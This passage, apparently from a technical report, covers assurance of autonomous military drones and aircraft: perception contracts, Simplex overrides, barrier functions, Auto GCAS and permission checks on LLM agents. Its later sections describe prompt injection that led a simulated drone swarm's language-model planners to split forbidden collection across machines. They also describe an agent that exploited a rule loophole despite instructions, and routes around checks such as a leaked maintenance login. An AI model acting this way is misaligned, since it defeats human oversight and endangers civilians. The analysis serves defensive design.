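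These networks were sabotaged, and an honest supplier's network would rarely behave so badly. Where a proof leaves a wide margin, as between 12 and 15 degrees of tilt, ordinary rounding is unlikely to matter. The result is more worrying for a military buyer, who has to consider that someone in the supply chain may have tampered with the weights. Szász and colleagues offer no complete remedy, but they suggest fixing the precision, rounding and order of every operation on the deployed machine and having the verifier follow them exactly. The processor and its libraries then become part of the trusted base, and a maker who switches to a cheaper chip has to repeat the proof.

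### Perception contracts

Proofs about a network's inputs and outputs work best when the inputs are a few meaningful numbers, as in ACAS Xu. A camera supplies thousands of pixels, but safety rules concern objects and distances. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) warns that proving a property of a model gives practical assurance only when engineers connect that property to what the whole system must do.

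A perception contract makes this connection by limiting how wrong the network may be. Suppose the example drone estimates its distance from the hospital zone with a camera and a neural network. At 20 m/s it needs 60 m to react and stop, so if it starts when the estimate falls to 65 m, it can tolerate an error of 5 m. With $d$ for the true distance and $\hat{d}$ for the estimate, engineers can prove that

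$$|\hat{d} - d| \le 5\ \text{m throughout the flight} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the drone stays out of the zone},$$

given the assumptions about braking and wind. The left-hand side is the contract. The proof doesn't need to look inside the network at all. If fog raises the error to 12 m, however, the drone may start braking only 53 m from the zone and end up 7 m inside it.

Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois and his colleagues developed the idea and applied it to cars that keep to a lane and aircraft that land themselves. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) moves from lane keeping, which is described by three variables, to an aircraft landing on a runway by camera, with six, and a drone flying through a series of gates, with twelve. An algorithm uses data and the safety requirement to work out the states and surroundings in which the aircraft can touch down safely and the drone can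 clear the gates. It can also find conditions that may break the guarantee, such as a low sun, so an operator concerned about bad light can set a specific limit on the operating envelope.

The weak point is the premise that the network stays within its error bounds. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mitra describes the evidence for this as a statistical guarantee. Engineers compare the network's estimates with measured positions and infer how often it will stay within the bound. The mathematical proof therefore depends on test data, which have to resemble the conditions of the mission. At the time of the article, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. Boeing had seen better runway alignment in simulation and planned to try the method on an experimental aircraft.

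Designers can make the contract easier to satisfy by giving the network less to do. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a landing system in which the network only finds the runway in the picture. Conventional software tracks the runway's corners and calculates the aircraft's position, and satellite navigation and radio guidance are available alongside the camera. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) uses no neural network to find the landing pad for a small quadcopter, only a printed marker and a camera. Position errors still arose, mainly because the camera and the system tracking the quadcopter were not synchronised. A contract therefore has to cover the whole chain from the sensor to the position estimate.

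Another approach includes a model of the camera in the proof. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The researchers join it to a generative model, a second network that generates the camera image for a given position. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A verifier can then check whole ranges of positions, but the proof covers only images that the generative model can produce.

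### Target recognition

The army might use a network to label vehicles in its drone's images as military or civilian. With today's tools, the maker might be able to prove that, for a particular picture of a lorry, changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1/255 would not alter the label. That gives some protection against an enemy who makes tiny adjustments to the image. The proof doesn't show that the label is right, since a network that calls everything "military" would pass every such test. It also doesn't cover the same lorry from another angle, under a tarpaulin or half hidden by smoke, because those pictures differ from the original by far more than 1/255.

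The maker can prove more when the input is a short list of measurements. If a network classifies radar contacts by speed, height and heading, a verifier could show that it never labels anything slower than a stated speed as a missile. The ACAS Xu proofs establish the same kind of claim. Such a guarantee would be useful, but it would still depend on the radar measuring speed correctly.

The army would most like to know whether the network ever labels a civilian vehicle as military. To prove that it never does, the maker would need $D$ to be the set of all images of civilian vehicles, which nobody can define. The maker could instead define $D$ as the set of images that a generative model can produce, but the proof would then not cover any vehicle or disguise that the model cannot produce.

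A perception contract doesn't solve this problem either. The drone can allow for a 5 m error by braking 5 m earlier, but no such margin makes up for mistaking an ambulance for an armoured car. The contract would have to require the right label every time, and the evidence for that would again be a count of correct answers on test images.

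## Independent safeguards that override the autonomy

The idea behind runtime assurance is that nobody has to prove what a neural network will do if a small, verified part of the system can always override it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes this method as "emerging as the dominant approach" for keeping real autonomous systems safe.

The case for an independent safeguard is mostly practical. In commercial aviation, a failure is "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would need more than 110,000 years to fly that long. Testing can't show that a neural network fails so rarely, and proof tools can't yet handle most of the properties that matter. A safeguard that doesn't depend on how the network works is no harder to verify when the network gets bigger, and engineers needn't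 verify it again after every retraining. This independence also helps a military that has already bought a system it can't analyse. Hobbs and colleagues caution that although runtime assurance is supposed to increase confidence, builders still need some confidence in the main controller.

### How the override works

The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described in the 1990s. A primary controller operates the vehicle and needs no proof. It can be a neural network, complicated conventional software or a human pilot. A backup controller carries out a simple manoeuvre, such as braking to a hover. A monitor reads the vehicle's position and speed and the primary controller's proposed command, and a switching rule determines which controller's command reaches the motors.

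In one common version, the system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where that command would put the vehicle a moment later.
3. The monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from there to its end.
4. If the simulated path stays within the limit and ends in a safe state, the switch passes the command. Otherwise it sends the backup command.

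The proof is an induction, like the one about the zone check. Suppose the backup can bring the drone to a safe stop from its present state. If the switch passes the command, the monitor has already established that the backup will still work from the next state. If the switch rejects the command, the backup takes over in a state where it works. The backup can therefore always bring the drone to a safe stop, whatever the primary controller commands. This assumes that the drone starts in a recoverable state and that the monitor's model predicts its motion correctly.

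Designers also have to decide when the backup returns control. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, a planner whose route still crosses the zone will turn the drone back toward it, and the drone may jerk back and forth at the edge. A latched design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as an operator's reset.

ASTM International issued the first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017. It follows the Simplex design, and a 2021 revision allows other kinds of filter. An aircraft under F3269 can have several backup controllers, for example one to avoid other aircraft, one to avoid the ground and one to stay out of no-fly zones, and these may conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and that might cross a geographic limit to avoid hitting the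 ground. Such a rule could send the example drone into the hospital zone to avoid a crane. The maker would have to either write that exception into the promise or spend more time and money building one system that plans around both dangers.

### The drone's stopping distance

Suppose the maker adds a Simplex monitor to the example drone, with a new backup controller that brakes to a hover. The drone now reacts faster and brakes harder than in the earlier calculation. Braking starts 0.3 s after the drone reaches the trigger distance, including the wait for the monitor's next check, and slows it at 5 m/s². The position fix can still be off by 5 m.

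At 20 m/s the drone covers $20 \times 0.3 = 6$ m before the brakes act and $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ m while they work. The override must therefore act at least

$$6 + 40 + 5 = 51\ \text{m}$$

from the zone. The monitor can also redo the sum for whatever ground speed $v$ it measures:

$$m(v) = 0.3v + \frac{v^2}{10} + 5.$$

In a tailwind that raises the ground speed to 30 m/s, this gives $9 + 90 + 5 = 104$ m, so the override acts earlier. This fixes the earlier example, where the drone reacted at a fixed distance and the wind carried it into the zone. But the braking figure is still an assumption. If the army's munition is heavy enough to reduce braking to 4 m/s², the drone needs 61 m to stop from 20 m/s, and an override at 51 m could leave it 10 m inside the zone.

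### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch goes straight from the planner's command to full braking. Control barrier functions let engineers build a filter that intervenes more gradually. They start from a model of the vehicle's motion,

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u.$$

Here $x$ is the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, and $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which the state changes. The control input $u$ comes from a set $U$ of inputs the motors can deliver. The term $f(x)$ gives the change without any input, and $g(x)$ gives the effect of the input.

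The engineers then choose a function $h$ that is zero or positive in the states they count as safe and negative elsewhere. By the definition that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, use, $h$ is a control barrier function if, in every state $x$ under consideration, the motors can deliver some input $u$ for which

$$a(x) + b(x)\,u \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $a(x)$ is the rate at which $h$ would change with no input, and $b(x)\,u$ is what the input adds, so the left-hand side is the total rate of change of $h$. (Control engineers write $a$ and $b$ as $L_f h$ and $L_g h$.) The designers choose $\alpha$, which must be a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$.

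The inequality lets $h$ fall quickly while it is large, but $h$ must fall more slowly as it nears zero, and at zero some available input must stop it falling. Ames and colleagues give a theorem that, under mild technical conditions, any controller whose inputs always satisfy the inequality keeps the system in the safe set.

For the drone, let $d$ be the distance to the edge of the zone, $v$ the speed towards it, and $u$ the acceleration towards it, between $-5$ and $5$ m/s². Leave out the delay and the position error for now. The drone needs $v^2/10$ metres to brake, so a natural choice is

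$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{10},$$

the distance it has to spare. Then $a = -v$ and $b = -v/5$. If the designers choose $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, an input is acceptable when

$$v\left(1 + \frac{u}{5}\right) \le 0.5h.$$

At 20 m/s, the filter works like this:

| Distance to zone | Spare distance $h$ | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | acceleration of up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | steady speed, but no acceleration |
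| 60 m | 20 m | braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 40 m | 0 m | full braking only |

The filter picks the permitted input closest to the one the planner requested. At 60 m, a request to hold speed becomes gentle braking, while a request to brake at 3 m/s² goes through unchanged.

The filter doesn't depend on how the planner works. This lets the operators of the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that outsiders use over the internet, run users' own control code without trying to verify it, because a barrier filter keeps the robots from colliding.

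Ames and colleagues also point out that if noise pushes a system out of the safe set, the inequality drives it back towards the set. This return requires some control power in reserve. Once the drone's $h$ is negative, the inequality requires harder braking than 5 m/s², which the drone can't provide.

Finding a suitable $h$ can be difficult too. A one-line formula is enough for a drone flying straight at a boundary, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the methods for finding $h$ for complex vehicles scale badly and often give needlessly small safe regions. That is one reason to simulate the backup manoeuvre during flight, as the Simplex monitor above does.

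### A 60 m error under jamming

The 51 m margin depends on the position error staying below 5 m, which an enemy can prevent by jamming the satellite signal. If the drone then falls back on its accelerometers to estimate how far it has moved, a constant accelerometer error of 0.03 m/s² produces a position error of $0.015t^2$ metres after $t$ seconds, which reaches 60 m in just over a minute.

If this 60 m error makes the zone look farther away than it is, the override acts when the drone is an estimated 51 m from the zone but actually 9 m inside it. The drone travels another 46 m and stops 55 m inside the zone, while its log shows a stop 5 m outside.

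The proof is still correct, but it establishes only that the drone stays out if the position error is at most 5 m, and on this flight the error was 60 m. Hobbs and colleagues note more generally that safety guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs significantly from it.

The maker can recover part of the guarantee by widening the margin as the last good fix gets older. With a reliable upper limit of 0.03 m/s² on the accelerometer error, the monitor adds $0.015t^2$ to its allowance, so just over a minute after losing the signal it brakes at 111 m instead of 51 m. After five minutes the extra allowance is 1,350 m, so the survey company can't photograph much of the neighbourhood.

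False satellite signals are harder to handle because the receiver still reports what looks like a fresh position fix, so the monitor does not widen its margin. A plausibility check on incoming data might catch a sudden 60 m jump but miss an error that grows by half a metre a second.

### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

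Auto GCAS is a Simplex design with a human pilot as the primary controller. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would enter a safety buffer above the terrain, the system takes control, then returns it to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

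The designers ranked the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. To do no harm, the system mustn't act during aerial refuelling, at speeds too low for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it. To avoid interfering, it mustn't act during landings, and the pilot can turn it off.

Hobbs and colleagues say that putting collision avoidance last in the system's order of priorities was critical to its acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, a recovery when no crash was imminent, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them unprotected.

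The designers therefore needed to know when pilots would feel that they should already have started a recovery. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various speeds and angles and began an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Engineers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that remaining is not considered a nuisance. Pilots can also select smaller buffers for low flying, but these give less protection.

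The ranking suits a cockpit, where the pilot will usually avoid the ground without help, but it is less suitable for the hospital zone. The survey company loses a few photographs to a false alarm, while a missed alarm could endanger patients, so "stay out" could reasonably come first. The army might feel the same pressure as the F-16's designers if it kept losing drones to unnecessary stops over enemy positions.

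In tests that ended in autumn 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. In the first save, it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack just before impact.

The highest official count comes from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL article counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. AFRL also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes in which the aircraft flies into the ground under control. The percentage is the developer's own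 estimate, but the saves are much stronger evidence than a simulation.

The US Navy will also install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin is to supply Israel with a system that can take control of an F-16 to prevent a crash.

Taiwan asked for Auto GCAS after a fatal crash in 2018, but its older F-16s have analogue flight controls that needed a special conversion. Taiwan still hadn't installed the system when an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the missing system. He said Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it can't act if that computer has failed. A monitor that shares a computer or a sensor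 with the controller it oversees is only partly independent, and the shared component belongs to the trusted base.

Auto GCAS also deals with a fairly easy hazard. Terrain stays in place, surveyors can map it in advance, and no one alters it to deceive an aircraft. A military drone may have to avoid moving vehicles and people who are hiding.

### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The US Air Force Test Pilot School has been flying AI controllers in the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026), citing Defense One, reports that test pilots used AI on board the jet to evade a simulated missile and that Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works acknowledged the experiment in February.

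MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, a post on a commercial aviation site, reports over 60 test flights between December 2022 and early 2026. They included a September 2023 dogfight against a human-piloted F-16, in which the two aircraft flew nose to nose and came as close as 2,000 feet. Safety pilots in the X-62A had a switch to disconnect the AI but reportedly never needed it. The post's headline calls the simulated missile attack "real", so its other claims need some caution.

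The record, if accurate, is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. Sixty similar flights without an intervention are statistically compatible with a true rate of one intervention in 20 flights. The flights also didn't test an automatic override, because the reported safeguard was a person with a switch. According to MiGFlug, the next step is to move the AI into prototypes of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which fly without a crew. With no safety pilot aboard, those aircraft will depend much more on automatic monitors.

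### Errors in the monitor

Hobbs and colleagues raise the objection "who checks the checker?" A second monitor would itself need checking, so supporters of Simplex prefer to keep the monitor, the switch and the backup simple enough to verify directly. An override also adds components that can fail or be attacked, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller would do the job.

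Even simple monitors can contain bugs. NASA engineers write monitors for experimental drones and rovers in a language called Copilot. A compiler turns each monitor into C code, and a mistake in the compiler can break a correctly written monitor. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks each compiled monitor separately. It tries to prove that the original and the C version will always trigger the same responses at the same steps when given the same inputs.

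When the team ran it on Copilot's own test examples, it exposed memory errors, wrong C code and mismatches between the two languages. In one case, the C code for a function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for an input of 0, when it should have given 0. A drone's monitor might use that function to determine whether the drone is moving towards the zone, moving away or hovering, and would then report hovering as an approach. Copilot's developers have fixed the reported bugs. The project took just under a year, far less effort than a fully verified compiler requires, so this kind of check seems practical for such monitors.

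Scott and colleagues distinguish this from whether the monitor enforces the property that people intended, which CopilotVerifier doesn't address. Suppose an engineer smooths the drone's noisy position data by averaging the last five readings, taken 0.1 s apart. The average lags 0.2 s behind the drone, or 4 m at 20 m/s. CopilotVerifier could prove that the C code calculates this average correctly, but the override would still act 4 m too late.

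Monitors are harder to trust when they depend on learned perception. Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex safeguard for vehicles and drones that use foundation models, large general-purpose networks such as language models. They acknowledge that perception errors inevitably carry over into the structured scene description that the rest of the system relies on. They want perception software to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, rather than present a doubtful guess as fact. This would help where the software can detect its own uncertainty, but confident mistakes would still get through.

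The hospital zone monitor avoids this problem because it needs only a position, a speed and a map. A monitor for "never fire on an ambulance" would probably need its own neural network.

### When there is no safe state

Every proof in this family also assumes that the backup can bring the vehicle into a safe state. A car or a hovering drone can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can move into a safe orbit. The vehicle must also be able to stay in that state. The example drone can't hover forever, so its monitor must reserve enough charge for it to reach a landing site outside the zone. Hobbs and colleagues similarly count running out of fuel as a violation in a spacecraft example.

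Stopping may be the most dangerous response in combat. A drone hovering at the edge of the hospital zone is an easy target, and if somebody shoots it down, its munition could land on the patients. It may also be unable to fly home if jamming has disabled its navigation. Auto GCAS can leave the flying to the pilot when a subsystem fails, but a drone has no pilot on board, so its designers have to choose a response in advance.

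Blocking the release of a weapon is often simpler, because a munition that stays on the drone can't hit the hospital from 310 m away. But holding fire isn't always safe. If a friendly aircraft crosses the Phalanx gun's line of fire while a missile is approaching, the gun can't defend the ship without endangering the aircraft. No backup action protects both, so the engineers can't write the switching rule until someone decides which risk to accept.

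Once a munition is in the air, there is little time to override it. If the munition can steer, its monitor could keep a patch of empty ground within reach and divert it there if something goes wrong. In the last seconds before impact, there may be no such patch within reach, and the monitor then has no backup manoeuvre.

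## Permission checks on the actions of AI agents

Runtime assurance for vehicles checks quantities such as position and speed. Armed forces and their suppliers also want to turn orders into tasks using language models, which are neural networks trained to generate text. An AI agent is a language model that can call other programs, known as tools, to search intelligence reports, point a sensor or send a message. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes one possible division of work, in which the language model interprets the commander's intent, allocates tasks, chooses sensors and replans after losses, while conventional controllers handle navigation and collision avoidance.

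A monitor that enforces stopping distances can't detect that an agent has sent a drone to photograph the wrong building, since the flight may be safe. An enemy can also cause such errors by planting instructions in a document that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. Current proof tools can't show that a large language model will ignore such instructions, so engineers add a permission check between the agent's decision and its execution.

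### From proposal to signed record

Suppose the army lets a planning agent assign tasks to several of the example drones, and the agent wants photographs of a bridge 450 m from the hospital. A permission check could work like this:

1. The agent proposes the flight.
2. Conventional software converts the proposal into a typed request, a form with fixed fields for the drone, the action, the coordinates, the time and the order that the flight serves. It rejects any form with an empty field.
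3. A policy program, which contains no language model, compares the fields with written rules and current facts. The bridge is outside the 300 m zone, the order is still in force, and this drone may use its camera.
4. The program allows the action, refers it to a person or denies it. Here it allows the flight. It would refer the release of a munition to an officer and deny a waypoint inside the zone.
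5. For an approved action, the program issues a permit that covers that flight alone. The drone's control software accepts no task without one.
6. The program records the request, the version of the rules, the facts it used, the verdict and any human reviewer. It signs the record cryptographically so that later changes are detectable.

Step 3 can go wrong if a good result on one rule makes up for a failure on another. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, gives an example from a software vendor's documentation. The vendor's program adds three weighted probabilities and quarantines a message if the total reaches 0.6. If nothing else counts against it, a message that is 85 per cent likely to be asking for login details scores only 0.38 and gets through.

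Zabolotnii, whose affiliations include a Ukrainian state institute for testing armaments, prefers mandatory gates, where a failed or unknown result at any one gate blocks the action. A weighted total of risk signals can be equally strict, but only with a low threshold. Suppose each signal is either on or off, signal $i$ has weight $w_i$, and the program blocks an action when the total reaches $\tau$. Every signal can block an action by itself only if $\tau \le w_{\min}$, where $w_{\min}$ is the smallest weight. With a higher threshold, the program allows an action when only the signal with the smallest weight is on.

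Zabolotnii compared the gates with the weighted total on constructed cases in which a coding agent tries to change a file. With example weights, the weighted total admitted 56 of 63 actions that it should have blocked. After it was tuned in hindsight, it made the same decisions as the gates. A language model from another vendor then wrote 124 new cases blind. The gates and the tuned total both let through 35 of the 79 bad actions among them, because neither method can block a hazard that it has no detector for.

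### The military case

Burak Oktenli, who researches how authority is governed in autonomous systems, makes the military case for permission checks in a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. American policy requires autonomous weapons to allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Oktenli argues that the policy provides no mechanism to ensure that anyone exercises this judgement before the machine acts, and he proposes three design properties to address this.

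He wants a mechanism outside the AI model to make the binding decision, preferably one anchored in hardware that the AI doesn't control. His example is a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers tricked a commercial model into treating break-ins at about thirty organisations as an authorised defensive exercise. The same deception could defeat a safeguard inside the model.

He also wants the system to pause before a high-stakes action and abort if approval doesn't arrive in time. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a minute, one in a hundred needs approval, and an officer spends 30 seconds reviewing each request. Every minute then brings 90 seconds of reviewing, so one officer can handle only two of every three requests. A system that proceeds unless somebody objects would take the remaining third of these high-stakes actions without review, while one that aborts by default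 would cancel them.

When a permission check requires an officer's approval, an enemy who jams the link to the officer can turn every request into an abort, and holding fire isn't always safe, as with the Phalanx gun. Oktenli responds to the complaint that checks slow a force down by arguing that commanders won't confidently send forward a system whose authority they can't limit. This argument is convincing for a strike near a hospital, but less so for defence against an incoming missile.

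Oktenli's remaining property is that an agent's authority depends on the target. An agent may reposition a drone or collect more sensor data by itself, but a strike that risks irreversible harm needs a person's explicit approval. He intends his three properties to address, among other dangers, steps that each look permissible but together cause serious harm. Scaling authority to the target doesn't obviously address that danger, because it leaves low-stakes steps to the agent.

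An undersea vehicle at depth can't refer decisions to an officer, so the separate governance container, or sidecar, that Fasano and Silva propose for these vehicles relies on decisions people made before the mission, such as a rule to abort when the sensors degrade. They want engineers to trace each prohibition to a specific hazard or a legal or ethical concern. The programme manager would certify the prohibitions separately from the vehicle's mission performance, much as independent safety authorities do for weapons.

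Fasano and Silva don't require the sidecar to run on a separate computer. Oktenli's hardware anchor is safer, because containers on one computer usually share an operating-system kernel, and an intruder who took over that kernel could rewrite the prohibitions.

### Two claims of provable enforcement

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines EBL-Core, a set of conditions that a check must meet before an agent's action can go ahead. The researchers, who work at a security company in Chengdu, intend it for high-risk actions, from payments to the control of physical devices. They give short proof sketches for six propositions but have not checked them with a proof assistant.

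One proposition concerns who can change the rules. EBL-Core has a root policy $K$, which local users can't alter, and an operational policy $P$, which they can. For the drones, a defence ministry might write $K$ and a brigade $P$. If $A(K, P)$ is the set of actions that pass both policies and $A(K, \varnothing)$ is the set that pass when there are no operational rules, then

$$A(K, P) \subseteq A(K, \varnothing).$$

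Every action in the first set has passed both policies, so it has passed $K$. The brigade can therefore add to the ministry's prohibitions, but it can't permit anything the ministry forbids.

Another proposition is that nobody can use a permit for an action other than the one it was issued for. The check computes a short fingerprint of the complete request and stores it with the permit. When the agent uses the permit, the check computes the fingerprint again, and changing even one coordinate gives a different fingerprint. This relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that nobody can feasibly find two requests with the same fingerprint. A permit also works only once, because the system marks it as used in the same indivisible step that carries out the action.

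Wu and colleagues acknowledge that several of these results follow directly from conditions they wrote into the rules. The hard part is meeting the assumptions that the check's software is correct, that the device does exactly what the permit describes, and that there is no other way to make the device act.

The team tested a small Python version that handles one type of action, money transfers. All 34 prepared requests and 15 further checks gave the specified results. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same permit arrived together, and exactly one succeeded. A separately written verifier gave the same results as the checker, although the two share some code.

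Physical devices remain future work and would be harder. EBL-Core cancels a permit if any of the recorded circumstances change before it is used. An account balance may stay the same for a minute, but a drone's position and battery charge don't, so the designers would have to decide which changes matter. A bank can also transfer money and mark the permit as used in one database transaction. A drone can mark its permit as used when it takes off, but the flight lasts several minutes, and the hospital zone may change in that time.

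In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team at the University of Science and Technology of China, translate each typed request into a logical formula. They combine it with the system's current state and a list of safety rules, then pass the result to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. If they can't, the guardrail blocks the action. The team proves by induction that a system that starts within the rules never breaks them.

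In the main experiment, an agent may send at most 500 units of money a day. Suppose it tries to get around the limit by making three payments of 200 in one day. The third would raise the total from 400 to 600, which contradicts the rule, so the solver rejects it. A check applied to each payment separately would allow all three.

The solver-based check made no errors with any of the five language models that produced usable runs. A conventional check of individual requests was right 50 per cent of the time with four of them, and a language model acting as judge was right between 43 and 100 per cent of the time. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average. Each attack in the test broke one of the rules the solver had been given, so the perfect scores show that the program works as designed, but not that the rules cover the attacks an enemy would choose. The team says the method proves only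 that no action breaks the written rules, which does not guarantee that every action is safe.

The theorem also assumes that the typed request accurately describes what the tool will do. The solver allows an action if it can find any way for all the statements to be true. If a request to fly a drone left out the destination, the solver could fill in one outside the hospital zone and approve the flight. The request must therefore fix every value that the rules depend on, as EBL-Core requires.

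### Harm spread over several machines

The payment limit works because a single check keeps a running total. But several machines with separate checks can together break a rule that none of them breaks alone.

Kekatos and colleagues simulated this with three surveillance drones and a ground vehicle, each with a language model as its planner. Their orders were to watch two sectors and not to assemble a complete intelligence profile of a protected site, "Facility X", without approval. A planted note led the planners to divide the forbidden work among the machines. One collected coordinates, another collected images, a third collected details of communications equipment, and the fourth collected access routes. Each task was permitted on its own, but together the machines completed the profile. They also exceeded a shared limit on radio transmissions, and one drone entered a sensitive zone without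 prior authorisation.

The researchers compared separate monitors on each machine with two kinds of joint monitor. One used whatever reports arrived. The other also tracked missing evidence, using numbered reports to detect gaps and a clock to detect when a machine had stopped reporting. When evidence was missing, it returned "unknown" instead of "no violation". They ran the mission under normal conditions, with one report lost, and with one machine jammed.

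| Monitor | No fault | One report lost | One machine jammed | False all-clears in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors | 0 of 3 violations found | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Joint, ignores missing evidence | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| Joint, tracks missing evidence | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3, 1 unknown | 1 of 3, 2 unknown | 0 |

Tracking missing evidence didn't find any more violations, but it stopped the monitor from giving the commander an all-clear without enough evidence to support it. Across this and three other types of mission, the separate monitors gave 18 false all-clears, the simpler joint monitor gave nine, and the one that tracked missing evidence gave none. There were no false alarms on a legitimate version of the mission.

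With a two-second timeout, the system wrongly reported a machine as silent about three times per mission. A ten-second timeout eliminated these errors, but the system then took about nine seconds to notice jamming.

The results are strong evidence that separate checks can miss a joint violation, since one example is enough to show that. They are much weaker evidence of how often a joint monitor would succeed in the field. Kekatos and colleagues describe the study as a controlled experiment, not a measurement of operational accuracy. They gave the monitor the exact four items that made up the forbidden profile. A patient enemy could still spread the collection over several missions. The main tests also assumed that the machines' reports of their own actions were truthful.

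The monitor also reports violations without blocking them, and it detects the forbidden profile only when the last piece is collected. To prevent a joint violation, a check would need a record of every machine's earlier actions before approving the next one, which is difficult to get when an enemy is jamming the radio.

Designers can avoid this problem for a numerical limit by dividing the allowance in advance. In one of the study's scenarios, the swarm may transmit 900 bytes in total and each machine up to 500, while the attacker wants to send 1,200. Two machines sending 600 bytes each would break their own limits, but four can send 300 each, and only a joint monitor catches them. If each of the four had a limit of 225 bytes, together they couldn't exceed 900, even if they had no contact with each other. But a machine with urgent news couldn't use the others' unused allowance.

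### Verifying the boundary as deployed

Both claims of provable enforcement assume that every action passes through the check. Suppose the drones' ground station has a maintenance login that accepts waypoints directly, and someone leaves the password where the planning agent can read it. The agent can then send a drone into the hospital zone without a permit, even if the proofs about the check are sound. Even the highest level of conformance to EBL-Core doesn't rule out this kind of bypass.

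Zabolotnii describes a reported case in which an agent found a way around the rules of its task environment, used it despite an explicit instruction not to, and saved it for later. In 2026, AI developers also found that boundaries they relied on to contain agents during tests had not held. These developers generally know their agents better than a military customer does, so a customer has little reason to assume that its own boundaries are sound because the design looks right.

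A buyer therefore needs evidence about the installed system, including its accounts, network connections and settings. Engineers can list every credential and interface that can make a drone move or release a munition, and remove the agent's access to any that bypass the check. They can also switch the check off and confirm that the drones refuse new tasks. A red team can start with the agent's access and look for another way through, as DARPA's did from inside the Little Bird's computer system. The buyer has to repeat this work after updates, since a new tool or a changed network setting can open a new route around the check.

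## Test evidence, assurance cases and official approval

A defence ministry buying the example drone will rarely ask for a proof that covers the whole machine. It gathers what evidence it can, mostly from trials, and an official responsible for the decision judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

This standard has advantages. A trial tests the actual drone, including any compiler bug or badly fitted sensor that the mathematical model left out. It can also cover constraints that nobody can write as a formula, because people can look at what the drone attacked and judge whether it should have. And the official can weigh the danger of fielding the weapon against the danger to soldiers of going without it. But it is hard to decide how much evidence is enough.

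### What the American directive requires

The American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. They apply to weapons, but not to unarmed vehicles, cyber tools or mines. The directive therefore does not cover an army drone that only takes photographs unless it is later armed.

For American purposes, the glossary also answers part of Sari's question about target selection. An operator who chooses a particular formation of tanks, for example, has selected a "specific target group", but one who chooses only a model of tank has not. So if the army tells the drone to find and strike any vehicle of a certain type, the drone is an autonomous weapon.

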